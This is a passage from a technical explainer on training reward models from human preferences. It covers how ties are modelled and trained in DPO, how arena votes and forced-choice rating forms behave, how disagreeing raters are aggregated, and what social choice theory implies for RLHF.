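A win for B gives the usual loss with a margin of $\alpha$. A tie gives the same loss as one win for B plus one win for A, each with that margin. The two wins push the gap in opposite directions, so a tie moves it towards zero.

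Davidson (1970) started from a different requirement, that the ratio of wins to losses should depend only on the two scores and not on how often people declare ties. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which gives

$$P(B \succ A)=\frac{1}{Z},\qquad P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{-d}}{Z},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{Z},$$

where $Z = 1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}$. When two responses have equal scores, $\nu$ is the odds of a tie against a clear preference. (Some papers absorb the 2 into $\nu$.)

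If the developer fits each model's tie parameter to these ten answers alone, both models can match the observed 60% wins, 10% losses and 30% ties exactly. For Rao-Kupper, $d-\alpha = \ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ and $-d-\alpha = \ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$, so the gap $d$ is 1.30 and $\alpha$ is 0.90. For Davidson, the gap is the log of the ratio of wins to losses, $\ln 6 = 1.79$, which is the same gap the developer would get by discarding the ties. Both models fit perfectly, so the developer can't tell from these ten answers which gap is right.

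In practice most comparisons have only a few raters, so developers choose one value for the whole dataset. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which means $\alpha = \ln 3$ (1.10) or $\nu = 1$. Guo and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper model with $\alpha = 0.5$ in their main experiments, which makes equally good responses tie about 24% of the time. These choices change the gap for the same ten answers:

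| Rule | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| Discard the ties | 1.79 |
| Half a win for each side | 1.10 |
| Toss a coin for each tie | 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 or 2.20 |
| Rao-Kupper, fitted to this comparison ($\alpha = 0.90$) | 1.30 |
| Rao-Kupper, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.05 |
| Rao-Kupper, $\alpha = 1.10$ | 1.45 |
| Davidson, fitted to this comparison ($\nu = 0.61$) | 1.79 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 2.20 |

The last gap is exactly twice the half-win gap because $Z$ is a perfect square at $\nu = 1$, which makes the three probabilities $\sigma(d/2)^2$, $\sigma(-d/2)^2$ and $2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2)$. Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, the loss is then the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applied to half the gap, with ties given a target of one half. In DPO, the gap is proportional to $\beta$, so Davidson with $\nu = 1$ is the half-win rule with $\beta$ cut in half.

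A single tie parameter can also fit badly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applied the two models to Chatbot Arena and found that the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tie parameter vary with the pair of chatbots reduced those errors about a hundredfold.

### Training DPO on constructed ties

Chen and colleagues tested both models in DPO, using ties assigned from automatic scores rather than by people. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. They paired the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English, and about 800 of each for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a first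 DPO model on human comparisons, then relabelled each post's comparison with the smallest reward gap under that model as a tie. This turned about 14,000 comparisons, or 15%, into ties.

They then trained ordinary DPO with and without the ties. For each tie they included, they still treated one output as the winner, either the translation with the slightly higher score or the summary the human rater had picked, and trained with a target of 1. Including ties usually made the results worse. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one, with $\beta = 0.3$ throughout.

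| Training | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| DPO, clear preferences only | 63.7% |
| DPO, ties trained as wins | 58.6% |
| DPO, ties trained as wins for the other response | 60.9% |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 68.0% |
| Davidson, with ties | 68.8% |

With 256 summaries, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the small differences could be due to chance. Reversing every tie didn't hurt, which suggests that the original choice of winner in those pairs contained little usable information. The advantage of the two tie models also depends on $\beta$. With the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO on clear preferences reached 71.5%, Davidson 71.5% and Rao-Kupper 68.0%.

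The tie models' more consistent benefit was that the trained model stayed closer to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two models' output probabilities. In Chinese-to-English translation, both tie models and DPO on clear preferences reached a BLEURT score of 67.1. At that score, the KL divergence from the starting model was about 12 for Rao-Kupper, 13 for Davidson and at least 29 for DPO.

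Chen and colleagues set $\nu$ to 1, so their Davidson results also apply to the half-win rule, although they don't present them that way. A developer can probably get most of the benefit by giving ties a target of one half and adjusting $\beta$. In these experiments, the harm came from training ties as wins.

Discarding ties also has a drawback. On new pairs of nearly equal translations, a model trained only on clear preferences had an average reward gap close to zero, but the gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2, and the model almost always gave one translation a much higher reward than the other. The standard deviation was 1.3 for Rao-Kupper and 2.0 for Davidson.

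*RENEW* (2026) compared discarding ties with giving them a target of one half, in models that predict what happens next in mazes and puzzles. The preferences came from an exact measure of error, not from human raters. The effect was small and inconsistent. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties lowered one method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 and raised the other's from 0.078 to 0.085, with wide margins of error.

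Ties may be more useful when a reward model has learned to favour a misleading feature, such as length. A tie between a long response and a short one is direct evidence against rewarding length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on a finding that training on ties reduces reliance on such features overall, and selects the ties expected to reduce it most.

### Testing three-way preferences on human ties

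Guo and colleagues' method, TODO (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization), is DPO with the Rao-Kupper model. They tested it on ties constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses, by treating two equal scores as a tie. They also tested it on human ties from Chatbot Arena votes. Each training set had 20,000 comparisons, so added ties replaced clear preferences. The table shows how often the trained Mistral-7B model picked the preferred response in 1,500 comparisons held back from training.

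| Dataset | Method | No ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 20% constructed ties | DPO | 76.40% | 75.00% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% constructed ties | TODO | 77.20% | 76.40% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% human ties | DPO | 77.47% | 76.33% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% human ties | TODO | 76.80% | 78.47% |

Human ties raised TODO's accuracy by 1.67 points, or 25 comparisons out of 1,500. This is weak evidence because the gain depends on $\alpha$. The figures in the table match the results for $\alpha = 0.1$. The gain fell to 0.93 points at 0.2 and 0.34 points at 0.5, and at 0.8 adding ties lowered accuracy by 0.87 points.

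As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO treated one of the tied responses as the winner, so its results don't test the half-win rule. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4o graded, still rose slightly, from 5.50 to 5.71, when human ties replaced clear preferences. TODO's score rose from 5.52 to 5.83.

The safest reading of these results is that replacing a sixth of the clear preferences with human ties did little harm. The choice is easier for a developer who has already paid for the ties, who can keep them without giving up anything else.

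### What arena votes add

The largest collections of human ties come from arenas, which use people's votes to rank chatbots. Most ranking systems move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a tie. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this practice, using 106,000 votes on text chatbots, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on models that handle images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were ties.

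The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, though they still predicted the draws. Average accuracy improved under all four rating systems, by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%. With Elo, the system best known from chess, accuracy on search assistants rose from 43.94% to 45.03%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

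To find out what draws depend on, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. They were about equally likely whether the two chatbots' ratings were close or far apart.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, by contrast, reports that closely matched chatbots tie more often. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for closely matched pairs. A pair's share of ties had a correlation of −0.575 with the size of the difference between the chatbots. Grouping votes by pair strengthens a correlation by removing much of the variation between questions, but it wouldn't nearly double the share of ties. The two analyses may also count different votes as ties, since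 their overall shares are so far apart (11% against 30% to 40%). Whether closely matched chatbots tie more often remains unsettled.

Ties can still be useful for training, despite Tang and colleagues' findings. A ranking gives each chatbot one score for all questions, so a tie on the height of Everest moves two chatbots' scores closer together, even though one may be much better at programming. A reward model scores individual answers, so it can learn that two answers about Everest are equally good and still learn that one program is much better than another.

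The link between ties and easy questions does carry over, so discarding ties changes the mix of prompts. If 35% of all comparisons are ties, a risk ratio of 1.37 implies ties on nearly half of the easiest prompts. A developer who discards ties therefore loses a larger share of those prompts than of the others, including many examples in which a short, correct answer was good enough. Because the tie rate varies with how easy the prompt is, one value of $\alpha$ or $\nu$ is also unlikely to suit every type of prompt.

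### Rules that developers have published

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave ties a target of one half when they trained the reward model for OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-based web browser. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also encouraged raters to record ties between responses of similar quality, but its published loss covers only pairs with a preferred and a rejected response.

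Later developers mostly avoided training on ties. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO only on comparisons where raters called one response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. For Qwen2, Alibaba sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest, so close pairs were rare.

Other pipelines record ties as preferences. Guo and colleagues found that 12.1% of comparisons had equal scores in a widely used version of UltraFeedback that records only a winner and a loser for each comparison. In one, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but the dataset still lists one as preferred.

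For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia left ties off the form and removed a comparison if even one rater marked "neither response is valid". If a comparison's combined score rounded to zero, it stayed in the public dataset, but Nvidia did not use it to train reward models. For the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia excluded only the individual "neither" answers, so a comparison could stay in the dataset based on the other raters' judgments.

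### Does forcing a choice create preferences?

Wang and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they left out the tie option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make raters look harder for small differences. The concern is reasonable, since marking a tie is the quickest way to finish a tedious comparison of two long responses.

The objection is that a rater with no preference must now produce one. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) showed in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if raters follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random whenever they would have recorded a tie, the Bradley-Terry model learns gaps that are too small. In the example of ten raters, it learns 1.10 instead of 1.30. The shortfall never exceeds $\ln\cosh\alpha$, which is 0.36 here.

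If raters without a preference choose at random, they favour neither side. If they fall back on something irrelevant, such as which response they read last, they can bias the data. In Nvidia's data, raters slightly preferred response 2 in 18.5% of comparisons and response 1 in 14.8%, so response 2 got 56% of the slight preferences, but it got only 52% of the stronger ones. This is consistent with order deciding some close calls, although Nvidia notes that response 2 may also have come from stronger models more often.

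Wang and colleagues defend forced choice by noting that raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of comparisons where the two responses had received the same helpfulness score. This isn't evidence that the preferences were real, because their method of combining answers, which keeps the three closest, can produce consistency by chance. Nvidia used three to five raters. If every rater had tossed a coin to decide which response was slightly better, the method would have recorded a preference in 25% of comparisons with three raters, 62.5% with four and all of them with five.

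Slight preferences can be unreliable even when raters are free to record a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when participants judged a pair a second time, they chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better. The samples are small, but a form that makes raters record ties as slight preferences adds to the least reliable category of judgments.

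A form can avoid the dilemma by asking two questions. Liu and colleagues describe a procedure in which raters first choose between A, B and a tie, and those who choose a tie then say which response they would pick if they had to. Raters can't save effort by choosing a tie, and the developer still knows which preferences were forced. If raters repeat their forced choices only about half the time when asked again, a target of one half loses no information.

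## Combining raters who disagree

Raters may give different answers to the same comparison, but training needs one target. The table shows the results of applying six aggregation rules to the earlier example, in which five raters scored B against A at +1, +1, +1, 0 and −3.

| Aggregation rule | Whose view prevails | Result for the five raters |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per comparison | Whichever rater happened to get it | B with probability 0.6, a tie 0.2, A 0.2 |
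| Majority vote | The largest group | B, with a target of 1 |
| Mean score | Raters who use the ends of the scale | 0, a tie |
| Every rater's label | Raters in proportion to how much they label | A target of 0.70 for B |
| Reliability weighting | Raters who usually agree with the others | B, unless the dissenter has a much better record |
| A jury with half its seats for the dissenter's group | Whoever sets the seats | A target of 0.44 for B |

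Many prominent developers train on the majority's choice and treat the other votes as noise, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how social choice theory applies to human feedback. Majority vote gives raters no reason to exaggerate, since a rating of −3 counts the same as a rating of −1. But it hides disagreement in both training and testing. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxic-comment classifier whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the evaluation also counted the labels of raters outside the majority.

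Raters can gain more influence over the mean score by exaggerating. If the dissenter had entered −2 instead of −3, the mean would have been +0.2 and B would have won.

Keeping every label and weighting them all equally gives a rater who judges 1,000 comparisons 100 times the influence of one who judges 10. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) correct for this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater supplied.

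### Weighting raters by reliability

Some raters are more careful than others, and a developer may want their answers to count for more. The difficulty is that nobody knows the right answers against which to check them. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard way around this in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together:

1. Guess the true answer to each comparison from the share of votes.
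2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is A, B or a tie. The resulting table is the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Guess the true answers again, this time letting raters with low error rates count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that the true answer is $t$ is proportional to

$$f_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j},$$

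where $f_t$ is the share of comparisons whose true answer is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the answer $y_j$ when the truth is $t$.

This example leaves out the tie among the five raters and assumes that A and B are equally likely beforehand. If the three raters who chose B are each right 60% of the time, their votes together multiply the odds of B by $(0.6/0.4)^3$, or 3.4. If the rater who chose A is right 90% of the time, that vote multiplies the odds of A by 9. The probability that A is correct is then 73%, even though three of the four raters chose B.

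*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds on this procedure. It takes the most probable answer as the label and drops the comparison if that answer is a tie. Each rater's reliability score is their chance of giving the correct answer, averaged over the three possible true answers. These scores are used to weight the comparison. If $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, ignoring ties, the agreement is $s = 1 - H(P)$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits (1 for an even split, 0 for unanimity). The weight is $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $\lambda$ controls how steeply it rises with agreement.

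If three of five equally reliable raters prefer one response, one prefers the other, and one calls a tie, then $P = 0.75$ and $s = 0.19$. With $\lambda = 1$, the comparison's weight is 0.59, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous comparison and 0.50 for an even split. It therefore counts two thirds as much as a unanimous comparison, and its target is still 1.

Applied to MultiPref, the method raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests where an AI model judges the responses. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The estimated labels mattered more than the weights. Llama scored 45.4% with the labels alone and 42.5% with the weights alone, which is below ordinary DPO. The method also labelled 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under plain voting, and dropped them all, so part of the gain may come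 from removing contested comparisons. Llama scored 45.2% when the only change was to drop the comparisons that raters felt least confident about.

The main objection is that the procedure treats agreement as reliability. Suppose each of many comparisons has five raters, three from a majority and two from a minority. The two groups always want opposite things, and nobody ever makes a mistake. Step 1 gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6, so step 2 estimates that majority raters are right 60% of the time and minority raters 40%. A vote from a rater who is right only 40% of the time is evidence for the opposite answer, so in step 3 all five votes favour the majority's answer. The odds become $1.5^5$, or 7.6 to 1, and one more round takes them past 25,000 to 1. The procedure then treats the two minority raters as almost always wrong, even though they are perfectly consistent.

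Real minorities agree with everyone else on most prompts, so the effect would be milder. A rater who disagrees with the others on one comparison in five would look about 80% reliable and would lose influence on those comparisons.

Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a "latent true preference". They say this is only a statistical device for combining conflicting answers and doesn't force a single correct answer on anyone, but that interpretation doesn't change the calculation. A stronger defence is that their method often turns a contested comparison into a tie instead of adopting the majority's answer, though dropping the tie also loses the minority's view. Their evaluation can't show whether a minority has lost out, because it relies on an AI judge with one set of preferences.

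The objection is much weaker if a developer measures reliability by something other than agreement between raters. The developer can score raters on questions with checkable answers, or on whether they repeat their own choices days later, and a consistent minority passes both tests.

The estimates also require a record of who gave each answer. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated answers at the same position in each list as coming from one rater, though they may come from many different people.

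### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues make the choice of raters explicit. They train a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment. A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly fills the seats with raters who match that description, predicts their votes and combines the results. The developer can change the jury without collecting new labels, or use different juries for different subjects.

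When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge toxic comments, they gave non-White raters 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did, and non-binary raters 31.5 times as much. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model that predicted individual raters' judgments had an average error of 0.62 points on the rating scale, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

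Suppose the dissenter among the five raters belongs to a group that makes up half of the intended users. Giving that group half of the jury's seats yields a target of 0.44 for B, which puts A slightly ahead. It also means that one person's rating represents half of the users, so if that person misread the scale, the error carries into half of the seats.

Sana and colleagues apply a similar idea to preference training. They use sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 raters from PRISM who match the US adult population on seven characteristics, such as age, religion and education. One version of their method trains only on the panel's comparisons. The other uses every rater's comparisons but weights each rater by their chance of selection, which gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw.

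They judged the resulting Llama models against 75 principles that a representative US panel had helped to write. Both versions beat unweighted training on all raters, and the single panel came first under all six ranking methods. This last result is a little puzzling, since the two versions have the same objective on average. The single panel may have been a lucky draw, or the models may have changed by different amounts during training, a difference that Sana and colleagues also measured.

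### A small gain for many or a large gain for a few

Choosing a jury determines who votes but not how much each person's benefit should count. Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 unit from A compared with B, and the other 40% gain 3 units from B compared with A. A majority vote picks A, but B gives more benefit overall. Averaged over all raters, the gain from B is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units, while the gain from A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

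One might expect Bradley-Terry training to side with the majority, because each vote counts once. Whether it does depends on how noisy the raters are. Suppose each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model based on their own benefit, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume. A rater who gains 1 unit from A chooses it with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and a rater who loses 3 units by it chooses it with probability $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$. A's share of the votes is

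$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.047 = 0.458.$$

B wins with 54.2% of the votes, and the reward model learns to score it 0.17 higher. Raters with a weak preference vote against their own preference 27% of the time, and those with a strong preference 5% of the time, so the raters' mistakes give the votes some information about preference strength.

If the raters are more careful, so that their choices follow $\sigma(2)$ and $\sigma(-6)$ instead, the result reverses and A gets 52.9%. This happens once raters are about 1.57 times as sensitive to differences as in the original example. A developer who improves the instructions could therefore turn a model that favours B into one that favours A, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

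Noisy votes don't measure average benefit. In a different population, 30% gain 4 units from A and 70% gain 1.19 units from B. B again gets 54.2% of the votes, but A now gives more benefit on average (1.2 units against 0.83). Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't correct this mismatch. Halpern and colleagues explain that it can happen whenever the chance of choosing a response is a nonlinear function of the benefit, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

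Asking each rater more than one question can help in principle. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences under certain assumptions about how raters value responses. In practice, the difference between populations may be hard to detect. If every rater judged this one comparison twice, 27.2% would change their minds in the first population and 26.1% in the second, and it would take thousands of raters to tell the two populations apart.

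### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two responses, a reward model also has to reconcile votes on different pairs, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which voting rule it follows. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average chance that a response beats another one drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model that can give each response any score. For each comparison, the slope of the loss is the predicted win rate minus the actual one, $\sigma(d) - q$. At the minimum, the slopes of all comparisons involving one response add up to zero (ignoring the small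 penalty on large scores), so the response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
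| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the higher Borda count, and solving the equations gives B a score 0.31 higher than A's. Without C in the dataset, A would score 0.41 higher than B. C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B that every rater likes less than B, yet including it changes the winner. Language models often produce such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires defining a measure of similarity between responses.

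Taking a majority vote on each pair first gives a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. It puts A first.

Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by lying about their preferences. If two of A's three supporters falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's count drops to 50% and A wins. A paid rater who sees a few random comparisons could hardly plan this, but an organised group that knows how the developer uses its votes could.

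The better rule depends on what the developer wants. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and critics say this leads to bland responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same ranking as average benefit if the hidden context adds independent noise from the same distribution to every response. This assumption is plausible for random lapses of attention, but it fails when disagreement centres on particular responses, as when only some students need to hear about a grant.

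They also studied hidden context using a dataset from Anthropic in which half of the comparisons asked which response was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then measured how often each preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, the one trained only on the harmlessness half 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. The 25.1% rate came from pooling two sets of raters who had answered different questions, not from anyone deciding that it was an acceptable compromise.

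A model that predicts a range of scores for each response can reduce the problem. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of that range gives heavy weight to one strong objection, and doing so cut the rate to 13.4%. The model picked the more helpful response 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model.

### When training overrules everyone

Voting theorists often compare rules by which axioms they satisfy, meaning properties that a fair rule should have. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable-sounding requirements. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, find that standard reward learning fails to meet even much weaker requirements.

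Two axioms for combining raters' preferences are Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majority's ranking if the majority's choices on all pairs form a single consistent ranking and the reward model can express it.

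The main assumption is that the reward model is linear. Each response has a fixed list of features, and training only chooses how much weight each feature gets. This is how a reward model works if the developer freezes the language model and trains only the last layer. The researchers also assume that raters have linear preferences and that everyone ranks all the responses. Under these assumptions, training with any of the usual loss functions, including Bradley-Terry, violates both axioms in some cases.

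In a simplified version of their construction, the features are detail and courtesy. Response A has 2 more units of detail than response C and 1 more of courtesy, and B has 1 more of each than C. Sixty percent of raters like both features, courtesy four times as much as detail, so they rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about courtesy, so they rank them C, B, A.

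Raters split 60–40 on every pair, so the best fit puts B halfway between A and C. The step from C to B adds detail and courtesy, and the step from B to A adds only detail. The two steps are equal only if courtesy has a weight of zero, and detail gets a weight of 0.27.

Suppose everyone also compares C with a response D that has 0.01 units less detail and 0.005 units more courtesy. The minority prefers D because it has less detail. The majority prefers D because the extra courtesy matters twice as much to them as the lost detail. The reward model still scores D below C, since one comparison between nearly identical responses only moves its weights to about 0.25 for detail and 0.04 for courtesy.

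The error in this example does little harm because the responses that training puts in the wrong order are almost the same. The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. When each response can be scored independently, Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda count and always respects unanimity. The failure arises when the same weights must serve every comparison, as they do to some extent in every practical reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to more flexible reward models.

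Training on majority votes restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the winner of each vote can restore both. They offer a different rule that satisfies both axioms. Among the responses that the reward model is able to rank first, it chooses the one that beats the most others, then fills second place the same way, and so on, never reversing a unanimous preference. The rule needs majority results for every pair of responses, which real datasets don't have. Researchers are still working out what would be lost by satisfying the axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) loosens the linear model to study this.

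### How much benefit the votes can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how badly a training method can do by its distortion, the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of what the method produces. If each group in the 60/40 example gets nothing from the response it likes less, B gives 1.2 units on average and A gives 0.6, so training a model to write A has a ratio of 2.

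Their benefits run from 0 to 1, and a number $\beta$ measures how sharply raters distinguish responses. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.) With one comparison per rater and many possible responses, every method has some population for which its distortion is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The 60/40 example with its original noise corresponds to $\beta = 3$, where the bound is 1.66. Without a drift penalty, the worst case for RLHF is between 1.66 and its square, 2.75. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

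The drift penalty can make distortion grow exponentially in $\beta$. This happens when raters mostly see comparisons with one response that the language model almost never writes. The scores then reflect how other responses fare against that one and give little information about how they compare with each other. Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential case in which the compared responses come from the starting model, though they haven't ruled one out. Sampling them from that model seems a sensible precaution.

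Nash learning, an alternative, reaches the lower bound exactly, with or without the penalty. It looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other permitted model, without using a single score. It also handles cycles, such as the one in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), where one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. A cycle can't be represented by scores, but a model can write each response some of the time. When there are only two responses, Nash learning picks the one with more votes, so it is no better than Bradley-Terry at distinguishing the two populations that each give B 54.2% of the votes.

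### Training for the worst-off group

An alternative to following the majority or the average is to try to help whichever group does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages. The first stage starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each rater to the model that best predicts their choices and refitting each model on its assigned raters. The second stage trains the language model, using at every step the reward model of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

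In the 60/40 example, if the model writes A with probability $x$, A's supporters get $x$ units on average and B's supporters get $3(1-x)$. The worse-off group gets the most at $x = 0.75$, where both groups get 0.75. A's supporters get a quarter less than under majority vote. The average benefit is 0.75, compared with 1.2 if the model always wrote B.

The rule doesn't take group size into account. If B's supporters were 1% of users instead of 40%, the model would still write B a quarter of the time. The rule also compares scores between groups, which ordinary preference data can't support. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of that group's predicted choices, but the other group then always counts as the worst off, so the model always writes the response that the other group prefers.

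Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4 to simulate raters from three pairs of groups with different preferences. Each cell gives two win rates against the starting model, the first judged by the first group's preferences and the second by the second group's.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
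| One reward model, first group 10 times larger | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| Maximin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

With maximin, the first group, the majority, lost at most about one point compared with the best result from any single reward model, including runs at other group sizes. The second group gained 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one run. These figures come from only 50 test prompts, so each has a standard error of about 7 points. The maximin reward models also seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the equal-sized run in the first row is the fairer comparison. The second group gained 2 to 8 points over that run. The groups' preferences may also have been fairly easy to satisfy together, since maximin did slightly better than the equal-sized run for both groups in every pair.

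### One label per comparison hides the choice

If a developer pays for only one label per comparison, no comparison has conflicting labels, so the dataset seems to need no aggregation rule. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting single labels as the conventional practice.

The raters still disagree, and the reward model combines their answers during training. Suppose 1,000 comparisons raise the same issue as the 60/40 example, and each goes to one randomly chosen rater who makes no mistakes. About 600 labels favour A and 400 favour B. A reward model that can't tell these comparisons apart learns a target of 0.6, as it would if every rater had labelled every comparison. The answers are still combined by Borda count, and only the raters the developer hired are counted.

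When only one rater labels each comparison, the developer can't tell whether five raters would have split 5–0 or 3–2. The developer also can't take a majority vote, choose another rule for combining labels, or estimate how often raters agree, because no two raters judged the same comparison.

Padmakumar and colleagues looked for signs of this in a popular reward model. For 150 pairs of responses, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but only at 0.57 when it had several. The estimates were guesses about other people's preferences, not votes. They may also have varied less for prompts with several good answers, which alone would weaken the correlation.

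Collecting one label per comparison can still be sensible on a fixed budget, because collecting five would leave a fifth as many comparisons to learn from. A developer who collects single labels can keep most of the options open by recording which rater gave each label and sending a few hundred comparisons to several raters. With the raters' identities, the developer can later weight a jury or fit separate reward models for different groups.

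## Discarding comparisons

Even after choosing an aggregation rule, a developer may give a weight of 0 to comparisons that seem too contested or too careless to train on. For example, Wang and colleagues published every step of their filtering for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, along with its effect on agreement between raters.

### Nvidia's filter, step by step

Three to five raters judged each comparison on the six-grade form described earlier, which has no 0. Nvidia then processed their answers in this order:

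1. Leave out every "neither response is valid" answer. Because of these answers and skipped tasks, fewer than 10% of comparisons had under three usable scores.
2. Keep the three scores that lie closest together and drop the others as outliers.
3. Drop the comparison if those three scores span more than 2 points. Scores of −3, −1, +2 and +3, for example, reduce to −1, +2 and +3, which span 4.
4. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number.
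5. Drop the comparison if the result is 0, as it is for −1, −1 and +1.

| Stage | Comparisons left | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | about 10,100 | 0.489 |
| After step 3, which drops 10% | 9,125 | 0.843 |
| After step 5, which drops 22% of the rest | 7,118 | 0.878 |

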